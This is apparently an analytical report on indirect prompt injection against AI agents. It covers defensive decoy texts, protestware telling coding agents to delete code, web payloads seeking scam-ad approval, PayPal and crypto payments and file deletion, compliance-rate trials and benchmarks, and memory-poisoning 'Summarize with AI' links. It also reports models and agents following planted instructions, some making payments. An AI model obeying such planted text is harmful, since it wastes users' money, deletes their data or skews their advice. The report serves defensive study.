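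The researchers did no runs with an ordinary decoy, so they can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the decoy. But an ordinary secret is unlikely to stop an agent so often, so the text almost certainly accounts for most of the drop. The results for individual models are less precise. If the researchers divided their runs evenly, each model had about 15 runs under each condition, and no successes in 15 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%.

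The researchers also screened candidate texts in a smaller simulation and kept only those that worked. Most candidates that stopped a model on their own in a prompt failed when the model read them in the middle of an attack, after tens of thousands of tokens of other material. Different models needed texts on different subjects, so a new model may need a new text. The researchers have not yet tested OpenAI's models, or models with their safety training removed.

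Schneier's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) identifies models stripped of guardrails as the main limit, because the method relies on those guardrails and more attackers will run models without them. A reader of his post expects attackers to notice the halted runs in their logs and filter out the text. Tracebit also expects attackers to adapt, but has added the feature to its product and published its texts. The test is a demonstration in an artificial account, so it doesn't show how often the method would stop a real intruder. A company's own AI agents could also read the decoy and stop, so Tracebit suggests choosing texts that affect only models the company doesn't use.

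### Access notice or interference

Few people would object to planting instructions to stop an intruder's AI agent, but planting them on public web pages is more contentious because an ordinary reader may be using the AI system that processes the page.

Site owners can already state their rules for crawlers in robots.txt, a public file that lists which crawlers may fetch which parts of a site, but it works only if the crawlers comply. Khodayari and colleagues point out that AI agents don't do so consistently. On this view, a notice in a page or header is the same kind of request, put where the agent is more likely to read it. Khodayari and colleagues say neither side is uniquely at fault and call for a machine-readable way to state access rules that owners can enforce.

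Owners also bear burdens that the people running the agents don't. The maintainer in Glama's account had reviewed and closed over 2,000 proposals by hand in a year when the number arriving rose to 20, 50 or more a day. He says it is demoralising to write careful feedback and then realise that a bot will never act on it. His emoji test required no extra work from human contributors.

The case against planting instructions is that they may harm someone other than the scraper they were meant to stop. A company that scrapes millions of pages may never notice one spoiled record, but someone who asks an assistant to translate the page will, and may have no other way to read it. Unit 42 rates ordinary anti-scraping text as low in severity, but rates text that makes an assistant refuse a page one level higher, alongside attempts to manipulate hiring software. Robots.txt lets an owner allow one named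 crawler and block another, whereas a payload in the page reaches every system that reads it.

Unit 42 rates the text by what it is meant to do and the damage it could cause, so the ratings are not evidence that readers have been harmed. The comparison with robots.txt suits text that states a rule, such as a request not to train on a page, but not the payloads that try to corrupt a system's output, which make up more than half of the instances in the collection. A crawler that ignores robots.txt still gets an accurate page, and anyone can open the file to see what the owner wants, whereas a payload that works gives the reader a wrong answer, usually without any sign of the cause.

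Hosting companies may settle some of these disputes themselves. Monperrus ended the white-text experiment because an unknown third party had reported it to the site's host as a policy violation, although the payloads contained only instructions to visit a harmless address.

The most heated argument so far concerns jqwik, a library that programmers use to test Java code. In May 2026 Johannes Link released version 1.10.0, which TechSpot reported contained an instruction telling AI coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. According to *protestware for coding agents* (2026), the library printed the instruction during each test run and then wiped it from the terminal before a person could see it, but an agent that captured the output received it in full. Link considers generative AI unethical, and his release notes strongly discouraged using the new version with coding agents.

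That warning is the best argument for calling the instruction an access notice, since Link had told people his terms. But a jqwik user whose complaint appears on OSNews objected that the instruction was destructive and hidden from people, and that the release notes stated the policy without explaining how the software would act on it. Crosley's *When the Maintainer Is the Attacker* adds that the usual protections against tampered software don't help, because the file is the genuine release from its legitimate author. Any files lost would belong to a programmer who had only installed an update. Link softened the instruction in version 1.10.1 and made it visible to people by default, but the library still prints it in every test run.

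## Malicious web pages aimed at ad reviewers, payments and files

In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a web page designed to get a scam advertisement past an AI reviewer. It published a full analysis of the page in March 2026, along with twelve other cases. The security company Forcepoint followed in April with ten payloads from live sites. The two collections include a request for $5,000 and several commands to delete files. Both firms present the technique as a weapon already in use, but they document only that the payloads were planted. Neither reports an AI system that followed one, or anyone who lost money or files.

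### An advertisement for military glasses

The page sold "military glasses" with a fake special discount and invented reader comments. Clicking the discount brought up a "Buy Now" button that led to a separate shop. Advertising platforms may use an AI system to check pages like this before accepting an ad, and the author had hidden text in the page for such a checker. The text claimed to replace the checker's instructions, stated that a compliance team had already validated the ad, and repeated the word "approved".

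Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on this one page, whereas 75.8% of the pages in its data have only one. All 24 are meant to produce the same verdict, but their placement and form differ. The page's styling hides some copies, and others are in an image's code or in attributes, which are values attached to page elements. Some can't be read in the downloaded source because a script decodes them only after the page has loaded. The author also translated some copies into other languages, encoded some or broke them into pieces, and wrote one to look like the data record in which a checker might store its verdict.

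The author probably didn't know how the checker would process the page. An extractor may drop some copies of the instruction, as one did with two of the instructions on Saxton's page about bins. A filter that removes a familiar English phrase may also miss an encoded version, which the model could still decode.

Only one of the 24 copies has to get through. If each had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed about 71% of the time. The real gain from repetition is probably smaller, since a model that ignores a request in English will usually ignore it in French too. Repetition also gives a security scanner 24 chances to notice the page. The author doesn't seem to have worried about that, and even left numbered labels in the source code naming the hiding techniques. The page looks like the work of someone who went through a list of published methods or pasted in the output of a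 tool that did.

Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a deployed ad checker, although it calls this case a real-world "bypass" of AI ad review in a heading. It also doesn't name a platform that received the ad. The page shows that someone running a scam thought an AI checker was worth attacking, but not that any checker read the text. Even if the ad had appeared somewhere, that wouldn't prove the injection worked, because scam ads also get past reviewers without one.

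### Four levels of severity

Unit 42 sorts payloads into four levels.

| Level | What the author wants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Useless output, with no lasting harm | Nonsense replies, very long replies, anti-scraping text |
| Medium | A biased answer or decision outside financial matters | A favourable verdict on a job candidate, only positive reviews, refusal to process a page |
| High | Money, or an audience for a scam | Approval of a fraudulent ad, promotion of a phishing site, purchases and transfers |
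| Critical | Damage to systems, or confidential information | Deleted files, a crashed machine, a company's contact data, a system's standing instructions |

The firm says it rates intent because defenders have little information about which payloads succeed. A "critical" rating therefore means that the result would be very bad if a system with the necessary tools followed the instructions, however unlikely that is.

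This produces some odd rankings. A single line telling the reader to delete its database is rated critical, while the glasses page, with 24 attempts and a working scam behind them, is rated only high. A copyright notice in plain view at the foot of a personal website, whose author also asks for a company's contact details, is rated critical too. To set priorities, a security team would need an estimate of how likely each payload is to succeed, which the scale doesn't include.

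### A betting site, a subscription and deletion commands

Eight of the twelve further cases are in the top two levels. One is a site that impersonates a well-known betting platform. A visible line in its footer presents it as the official site for India and the only trusted source. Unit 42 classifies the site as phishing and thinks the line is there to make AI assistants recommend it. This may be one of the more practical attacks in the collection, because it doesn't need an agent that can pay or run commands. It works if an assistant repeats the claim to someone who then visits the site. The line also looks much like ordinary advertising, which makes it harder to filter out.

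Four cases involve payments:

- A script on the landing page of a service called LLM7 directs agents to a subscription page for its paid "Pro" plan and has them start a Google login. Unit 42 describes this as an attempt to subscribe a victim without consent. The same passage lists the plan's limits and features, so it could also be clumsy product information for AI tools.
- Off-screen text on a running blog orders an agent to buy a $45 pair of shoes immediately, and presents the purchase as a test that the agent would otherwise fail.
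- The metadata of a site offering 3D models points agents to a donation page run by the payment company Stripe.
- Two sites with "pumpkin" in their names have a hidden request to send $5,000 through PayPal.

The deletion commands are cruder. Besides the line about the database, Unit 42 found a page that combines a complaint about scraping with commands to erase the file system and crash the machine with a program that keeps copying itself. Its author seems to have had the same grievance as many site owners who plant defensive text.

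The remaining cases are milder. The owner of a spa in Costa Rica wants only favourable reviews, and a job candidate wants a favourable assessment. Eric Bailey's "cabbage" instruction, which asks for five million repetitions of the word, is also on the list and is rated low.

### Shares without totals

The twelve cases Unit 42 chose are more serious than the collection they came from. In the data from Unit 42's own monitoring of the web, the most common aim is irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%).

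Unit 42 doesn't publish the number of payloads behind these shares or say whether it counted pages or individual attempts. The 9.5% could be two cases out of 21. It could also be the 24 attempts on the glasses page in a collection of about 250, which would make one scammer responsible for the whole category. The share for data destruction is hard to interpret for the same reason. Only about 1% of the instances Khodayari and colleagues collected contain commands. A security company's monitoring may well find more dangerous pages than a general web archive does, but we can't tell how many more without totals.

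The two collections also differ in how often the payloads were hidden. Unit 42 classes 37.8% of its payloads as visible plain text, 19.8% as text in attributes, and 16.9% as text that styling stops the browser from displaying. (The description attached to its chart gives 18.6% for attributes, but the shares add up to 100% only with 19.8%.) Khodayari and colleagues found very little visible text. Half of their collection was in response headers, which Unit 42 doesn't mention as a hiding place. That explains only part of the difference, because only about 5% of their payloads outside headers were visible, if the instances they could check are typical.

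The rest of the gap may come from how each team decided what counts as visible. Khodayari and colleagues checked visibility in a browser. Unit 42 doesn't describe such a check, so its "visible" group may include hidden text whose hiding method its software didn't recognise. Some text in the group is in plain view, such as the betting site's footer.

Most payloads are worded simply. Unit 42 classifies 85.2% of them as social engineering, meaning they present the request as a security update, a test or an order from someone in authority. Split text and garbled text account for 1.8% each, so the glasses page is unusual in both its wording and its number of attempts.

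### Forcepoint's ten payloads

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes what Forcepoint's researchers found when they searched live websites for four stock phrases, such as "If you are an LLM".

| What the text asks for | Where it sits | Forcepoint's label |
|---|---|---|
| "The secret API key", and silence about "the flag" | Code comment | Theft of access keys |
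| Refusal to answer on copyright grounds, with a poem about corn instead | Hidden element | Denial of service |
| A visit to an administration page | Code comment | Unauthorised navigation |
| That the assistant send users to the site | One-pixel, nearly transparent text | Traffic hijacking |
| Credit for the author, a suggestion to hire him, and the word "cows" repeatedly | Hidden footer paragraph | Brand promotion |
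| Deletion of a folder | Visible text | Data destruction |
| A $5,000 PayPal transfer | Code comment | Financial fraud |
| Changed output | Text hidden from people, including those who use screen readers | Output hijacking, possibly a probe |
| A generic refusal | Code comment | Denial of service |
| A donation through Stripe | Metadata | Donation scam |

Sewani treats all ten as attacks, but several have more ordinary explanations. The corn poem and the cows resemble the pranks and protests in the large web surveys. The request for a refusal contains a string that looks like one of Anthropic's internal control codes, and its author labelled it "AI funnies". Sewani suspects the label is a disguise meant to pass for a developer's note, but it could just as easily be a real one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* calls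 several of the ten "fairly innocuous".

The request for an API key, a password that lets one program use another's services, sounds much worse, but the page may be a puzzle whose author didn't want AI tools to solve it, since "flag" is the usual name for the secret string that players have to find in a hacking competition. Sewani doesn't mention an address for an agent to send the key to. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes more complete attempts among Google's findings, with instructions to collect credentials and email them to a particular address, though Google still considered such payloads unsophisticated.

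The visit to the administration page also has an innocent explanation. If the page is on the author's own site, it could be a honeypot for automated visitors. Sewani is right that an agent logged in as an administrator could expose something private, but few visiting agents would have administrator access.

Sewani thinks the deletion command targets backups, because of the folder's name. But the path he gives is relative, so the command would delete only a folder of that name inside the folder the agent was working in. On most computers it would do nothing. Whoever wrote it may have had a particular machine in mind, or may have copied the line without thinking about it.

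Sewani suggests that attackers widely distribute the payload he considers a probe so they can learn which AI systems are vulnerable before they try anything more harmful. That would be a sensible way to prepare an attack, but he names only one site with this text and doesn't explain how its author could learn that a system had followed it.

### The same $5,000 request in both reports

Unit 42 and Forcepoint reported the same PayPal case about seven weeks apart. Unit 42's list of addresses includes a site called "perceptivepumpkin", another called "shiftypumpkin", and a PayPal account also called "shiftypumpkin". Forcepoint's case is also on "perceptivepumpkin", with the same payment amount and the payload hidden in the same place. Infosecurity Magazine described all ten of Forcepoint's payloads as new, which was wrong for at least this one.

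It is less clear whether the two donation cases are related. Both pages have a Stripe link in metadata written for AI systems, but Unit 42 reported one on "storage3d" and Forcepoint reported the other on "archibase". One person could own both sites, or one owner could have copied the other. Comparing the payment links would probably settle it, but only Unit 42 printed its link. No other site is on both lists.

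Sewani argues that the PayPal text is a real attack rather than a test because it gives an exact amount, link and steps. This is weak evidence of intent, since a prankster could include the same details. The account has the same name as one of the sites, which would be careless for a thief, and a $5,000 transfer is large enough for a user or a bank to notice. The text would still be dangerous to someone whose agent had access to a PayPal account and could make payments without asking. Neither firm reports that such an agent visited the page.

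A later case looks more like a serious attempt. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, one site claimed to offer a Python programming library. Its owner had filled the page with search terms a developer might use after getting an error message. Human visitors saw a demand to pay for a "developer key", while off-screen text gave AI agents step-by-step instructions for paying a "license fee" of 0.0012 ether.

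Here the payment fits the task, because a developer's agent looking for a library could plausibly be required to pay a small fee, whereas summarising a page gives an agent no reason to send a stranger $5,000. Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects that the operators chose amounts of $1 to $5 to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. When Zscaler tested the page on an agent in an isolated environment, 4 of 26 models made the payment.

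Ether payments are recorded on a public ledger, so they can be checked here, unlike in the PayPal case. The wallet had received some money, but not in the amount the page requests, so there is no sign that an agent had paid through the page. Zscaler also traced the operator to a GitHub account with ten repositories tied to similar sites, some of which ask for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. If those sites use the same wallet, some of the money it received could have come from an agent that paid through one of them.

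### Sales interests and press errors

Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint both sell protection against the attacks they describe. Unit 42's summary lists four of its parent company's products, and Sewani's post ends by telling customers that Forcepoint blocks the ten addresses, so both firms have a reason to describe a joke as an attack. They are much less likely to have invented the payloads, since they published screenshots and the names of the sites, and both found the PayPal text. Google, by contrast, sells an assistant that reads web pages, so it benefits if people think the threat is manageable, and its researchers did find mostly experiments and pranks.

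Some of the exaggeration in the press began with the firms' own wording. Sewani concludes that in every case an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes", but he documents no such action. Unit 42's "bypass" heading also encouraged exaggeration. AI Productivity's *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web* calls the glasses page the first documented case of prompt injection "being used successfully" against a commercial moderation system, but Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed success.

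Other mistakes came from mixing up Google's post and Forcepoint's, published the same week. Help Net Security covered both and correctly credited Forcepoint with reporting the PayPal and Stripe cases. Miner World's *Google*, an article on a Russian cryptocurrency site, credits Google with reporting payloads aimed at PayPal, but none of the malicious payloads in Google's post involves a payment. The article also claims that billions of pages contain hidden instructions, apparently confusing the size of the archive Google searched with the number of payloads in it.

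AI News (2026) reported that public web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed the warning to Google's researchers. But Google's post describes text on web pages and doesn't identify a hijacked agent. The article's example, in which a recruiter's agent emails a staff directory to an outsider, is hypothetical.

Freestone (2026) writes in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* that Google and Forcepoint reported attacks on AI systems in real use that resulted in stolen data and credentials. Neither reported that. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, a data governance company. His advice, which doesn't depend on the false claim, is that firms should control AI systems' access to data instead of relying on the model to behave as intended.

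He also cites GrafanaGhost, a flaw in the AI assistant of Grafana, a tool for monitoring computer systems. Researchers at Noma Security placed instructions in web addresses that Grafana recorded in its logs, and when the assistant processed the logs, it sent company data to an outside server. This is stronger evidence than any of the planted pages that a commercial product can follow a stranger's instructions. But the researchers carried out the attack themselves to demonstrate the flaw, which Grafana's assistant no longer has. It was not the criminal attack that Freestone's article announces.

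## How often models follow the instructions found on real pages

Outsiders can't see what deployed assistants did with the payloads on public pages, so Khodayari and colleagues tested a sample in the laboratory. They removed duplicate payloads from their web scan, chose one page for each remaining payload, and drew 100 of these pages at random. They gave each page in four formats to 13 models and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. They read each answer to see whether the model had followed the payload instead of summarising the page, and whether it had pointed out the injection.

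The models followed the payload in 81 runs, a compliance rate of about 1.6%. Each distinct text has the same weight in this sample, whether it appears on one page or thousands, so the rate is an average across the different payloads found on the web, not across the pages that contain them.

### Why plain text helps the attacker

Compliance depended heavily on the format. Each row below covers 1,300 runs.

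| What the model received | Followed the payload | Run failed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain text extracted from the page | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

In source code, a hidden instruction carries signs that somebody hid it, such as comment marks or a style rule that shrinks the text to one pixel. Extracting the text removes those signs, so the instruction looks like any other sentence, as it did on Saxton's page about bins. Khodayari and colleagues think this is why models followed the instructions most often when they were given plain text.

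The failed runs make the rates harder to compare. Source code and server responses are much longer than the text of a page, and some exceeded the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. A model that produced no usable answer couldn't follow the payload, but its run is still counted as non-compliant. Khodayari and colleagues therefore warn against treating the low rates on long inputs as evidence that the models resisted the payloads.

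But the failures explain only a small part of the gap. Leaving them out raises the rate for source code from 1.1% to about 1.4%, and the rate for server responses from 0.2% to about 0.3%. This correction may be too small, because small models had the most trouble with long inputs and were also the most likely to comply. But even if models had complied in the failed runs as often as the same group of models did on plain text, the combined rate for source code and server responses would be only about 1.7%, less than half the plain-text rate.

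The plain-text rate may understate how often models comply with payloads they receive. Extraction normally drops headers and comments, so the model probably never received the payload in some of the plain-text runs. Khodayari and colleagues don't break down the results by payload location. If half of the 100 payloads were in places that extraction drops, the models complied with nearly 8% of those that reached them as plain text. Snapshots can also lose hidden text, which may partly explain their low rate.

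### Small models and ignored warnings

The three smallest models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, accounted for 50 of the 81 cases of compliance but less than a quarter of the runs. They complied in 8.0% of their plain-text runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, complied in 5 of their 800 runs (0.6%), apparently always on plain text.

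The large open models followed the instructions more often (1.2%) than the medium ones (0.6%), so size alone doesn't explain the differences. Age may also matter, since the large group includes Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, while three of the five medium models belong to the newer Qwen 3.5 family. With only 14 cases in the large group and 12 in the medium group, the difference could also come from a few texts that happened to work on one model.

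Closed models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs, and small models did so in 4.8%. In about 70% of all runs, the model gave a usable answer without following the payload or mentioning it, so a user would have had no sign that the page contained an injection.

In six runs the model recognised the malicious instruction and followed it anyway. Some of these answers switched to German or took on the style the payload asked for, and others gave the requested output along with a warning about the page. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that recognising an injection doesn't neutralise it, but they don't establish why. One likely reason is that a model generates both the warning and the rest of the answer token by token, and nothing forces the two to be consistent. The model may also treat a request for German as harmless. Either way, a warning in the answer helps only if the surrounding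 software checks for it or the user reads it in time.

### What the trials leave out

The models in these trials had no tools, so they couldn't carry out payloads that require an action, such as opening a web address or emailing a secret. Khodayari and colleagues tested only summarising, and rates may differ for other tasks. They also didn't test whether a payload that changes a model's answer would then change an agent's later actions.

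The 1.6% rate also doesn't account for competent attackers. Nearly all of the collected payloads use the best-known form of the attack, a plain order to drop the task, which developers have had the longest to train against. Few of the people who wrote the payloads had any way to learn whether they worked. An attacker who can try many versions against the same model, and keep the ones that succeed, should do much better.

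### A planted page has to be found first

The trials also began with the planted page already in the model's input. When a user asks a question without naming a page, the assistant first has to select what to read. Many systems do this with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares the question's list with each document's list and passes the closest few documents to the language model.

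In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a USENIX Security conference paper, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a search returns planted text. They used 11 standard document collections, the largest containing 8.8 million documents, with 100 questions for each. For every question, they added one planted text to the collection and checked whether it appeared in the top five results.

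Without tuning, the planted text never reached the top five in any of the 11 collections. When the researchers tuned the text to a particular question, it reached the top five almost every time in most collections, and usually more than 80% of the time in the two hardest. The size of the collection made no visible difference. Tuned text failed more often where it competed with many genuine documents that closely matched the question.

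Tuning requires the attacker to predict the question and have access to the right embedding model. On a set of financial questions, text tuned on a small open model reached the top five search results only 10% of the time when the search used OpenAI's embedding model. Tuning worked much better with other pairs of models, but Chang and colleagues suspect that an attacker would need to know, or guess well, what kind of model the target uses.

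Ordinary payloads may still be retrieved, despite the result for untuned text. The planted text in this test was only an instruction to answer "Yes", with no subject matter for a search to match, whereas a payload on a real page usually sits among genuine content. A search for bin collection days could retrieve Saxton's page because of its timetable, and the planted instructions would come with it. The operator of the fake Python library that Zscaler found had filled the page with developers' search terms so that searches would retrieve it.

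Some systems give the model a document without searching for it first. A user may ask for a summary of the open page, an agent on GitHub may read every new issue, and trials on scientific manuscripts give the model the manuscript directly. The retrieval barrier protects mainly against text that strangers plant in a large collection, which reaches the model only if someone's query retrieves it.

Planted text that gets past that barrier can do a lot of damage. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of emails on a common topic, and a single planted email got a group of cooperating agents running on GPT-4o to send out the keys used to log in to other computers. This worked in over 80% of trials. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist injections much better.

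### How well the newest models resist

Developers now publish the results of injection tests in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. A success rate in these cards means little without the number of attempts the attacker had. The clearest comparison comes from a test that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and two government institutes, one British and one American, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. It has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. The attacker succeeds "within 15 attempts" if at least one of 15 attacks works.

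Schneier (2026) quotes the July results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The later figures in the table come from Gray Swan's public tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Results from |
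|---|---|---:|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% | Gray Swan, late 2026 |
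| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% | Gray Swan, late 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64.7% | Gray Swan, late 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% | Gray Swan, late 2026 |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

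Anthropic helped design the July test and its own models took the top places, which alone would be a reason for caution. But Google's models came first on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with Anthropic's close behind, and Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself. The July and late-2026 figures may not be directly comparable, because the tracker refers to version 2.0 of Gray Swan's injection benchmark, but a change of version is unlikely to explain the difference between 2% and 94%. Anyone can download and run an open model such as Nemotron, so an assistant built on one may have none of the resistance that the best closed models show.

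Gray Swan also runs public contests. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only about a quarter of the participants ever succeeded, which shows how much success depends on who is attacking. The contest total isn't in the table because it doesn't separate injections from other attacks.

OpenAI reports its results differently. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the company's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% resistance to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect, or failure rates of 0.01% and nearly 3%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the earlier GPT-5.6. A resistance score can't be compared with a rate for 15 attempts unless the number of attempts and type of attack behind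 the score are also reported. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 only against attacks it already knew, on one kind of connection to outside data.

Fixed sets of known attacks soon stop being informative. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too well for the tests to distinguish between them. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model to invent new attacks. Anthropic's July test likewise replaced one that its models had almost saturated.

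The software around a model can matter as much as the model. When Opus 4.8 controlled a browser, 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded without added safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. No browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 with safeguards on, and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports a 3.70% success rate without them. The safeguards look for injections in the pages the model reads, and a second program reviews risky actions before they happen. A developer who builds a browser agent on the model without similar checks should expect a rate closer to the one without safeguards.

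Expert attacks on Opus 5 succeed less often per attempt than the jokes and protests did in the summarising trials, partly because the trials used weaker models. The two tests probably also differ in what counts as success. Khodayari and colleagues counted any answer that followed the payload, including one in German, whereas attacks in security tests usually aim at something harmful, which a model has more reason to refuse.

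### From a rate to a number of successes

Suppose a system reads N planted texts and follows each with probability p. On average it will follow N × p of them, and the chance that it follows at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Even at a low success rate, some attacks get through if the system reads enough planted text. At the 1.6% rate from the summarising trials, 100 planted texts would produce an average of 1.6 successful attacks, with a 79% chance of at least one. At the 0.2% rate that Opus 5 showed on a single attempt, 1,000 texts would produce an average of two, with an 86% chance of at least one.

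If 8 in every million pages contain planted instructions and models comply 1.6% of the time, a system that opened pages at random would follow one payload in about 8 million pages. A service that opened a billion pages would follow about 125, many of them requests for nonsense. These estimates are rough because assistants don't open pages at random, the web scan missed some payloads, and the trials weighted rare and common texts equally.

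The average number of successes, N × p, holds whether or not the readings affect each other. But the formula for the chance of at least one success assumes that readings are independent, meaning that whether the system follows one text is unrelated to whether it follows the next. Actual tests don't fit that assumption. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's failure rate as 4.7% after one strong attack, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

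The gap was even wider for Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 25 would almost certainly succeed, but the chance of any success after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a coding environment, 200 attempts against the same model all failed. Apparently an attack succeeds within a few attempts in some situations and keeps failing in others.

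On the web, successes should cluster even more, because many users' assistants run on the same model and read the same unchanging text. Whether a payload works or fails on one assistant, it will probably do the same on most others. An average of two successes in 1,000 readings could therefore mean that one text in 500 works every time. A developer who tested the model on 100 random texts would have about an 82% chance of missing every such text.

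## "Summarize with AI" links that plant recommendations in assistants' memory

A planted instruction usually affects only the conversation in which a model reads it. But many assistants now save facts about their users and load them into later conversations, and some companies have tried to add recommendations for themselves to this memory. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that 31 companies, all real businesses rather than hackers or scammers, had put instructions to do this behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links.

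### From a click to a saved preference

Most major assistants accept links that contain a request in the web address, and they copy the request into their input box when the link opens. Briefly's *Microsoft*, a repost of an article from The Register, describes a harmless test in which such a link made Perplexity, an AI search service, summarise a news story in pirate speak.

Suppose a visitor to a company's blog clicks "Summarize with AI". The link opens an assistant with a request already filled in, containing instructions to summarize the article and to remember the company as a trusted source on its subject. Depending on the assistant, the request runs at once or waits for the visitor to press send. The visitor gets the summary, but if the assistant also follows the second instruction, it saves a preference the visitor never expressed.

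When an assistant saves something to memory, it stores a piece of text with the user's account and adds it to the model's input in later conversations, without changing the model itself. The text can be a detail of a past project, a preferred writing style or a standing rule, such as to cite sources. LLMrefs, which maintains a code library for making the buttons, says in *How ChatGPT memory works, reverse engineered* that they work because ChatGPT saves a fact when the user tells it to or confirms it. ChatGPT also keeps a detailed summary of past conversations, which Willison warns can invisibly affect its answers. A planted request might therefore end up in that summary even if ChatGPT doesn't save it as a fact.

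Once the assistant has saved the preference, it remains even if the company removes the button from the page. Deleting the conversation may not remove it either. In *AI that remembers*, Zahn (2026) notes that users must delete some stored memories separately, whereas deleting a conversation with Claude also removes what Claude remembered from it.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' memory, includes a test of an agent built on Letta, a system for agents with long-term memory. In one test, a planted instruction about email entered the agent's memory during the first session, and Letta was still supplying it to the model before session 20. According to *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), agents receive memory as trusted context, so a stranger's text may carry more weight there than on a web page.

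### Fifty requests in 60 days of email

Microsoft's researchers came across the links while looking into other kinds of prompt injection, according to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026). They reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct requests targeting assistants' memory (the post's introduction says "over 50"). The 31 companies behind the requests came from 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, software and recipes.

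Microsoft lists the link formats for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes a screenshot of a real site with a row of six buttons, one for each of these assistants and one for Google's AI.

Most of the published examples are a single sentence telling the assistant to summarize the page and remember the site favorably. The most aggressive contain full marketing copy, such as a list of a sales platform's features. One example came from a security vendor, and several promoted health or financial sites, where a biased recommendation could do more damage than on a recipe blog.

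Probably well over 31 companies use the technique, because Microsoft counted only links that turned up in email. Its count would miss a button on a web page unless somebody had also emailed the link. Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, an article by the search consultant Casey Markee, reports that hundreds of bloggers have experimented with AI buttons, though many of those buttons may not mention memory. The phrase search by Khodayari and colleagues probably missed these requests too, because they are worded as a polite second task and appear in the encoded text of a link.

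The count also doesn't show how many people received or clicked the links. Some secondary accounts got the count itself wrong. The summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), which is labeled "AI generated", reports the 50 requests as "over 50 companies".

### Whose instruction is it?

A third party writes the request for its own benefit, and the user may get worse advice as a result. In those respects the injection is indirect, although the model receives the request as the user's own message, as it would in direct injection.

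How the text reaches the assistant affects which defences work. Developers try to stop indirect injection partly by separating the user's instructions from outside content, and Microsoft lists this among Copilot's protections. That separation can't help if the software has already classed the company's sentence as the user's instruction. The developer would need to treat text from a link as outside content until the user accepts it, for example by leaving it unsent and asking for confirmation before saving anything.

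Whether a user has accepted the request depends on what they could see. A browser can show the link's address when the user hovers over the button, and the request appears in the assistant's input box after the click, so it isn't hidden text in the usual sense. But the address is long and encoded, and phone users can't hover over the button to see it. In the screenshot of Microsoft's test that The Decoder describes, the assistant had already begun answering while the request was still displayed, so reading the box would not have stopped the request.

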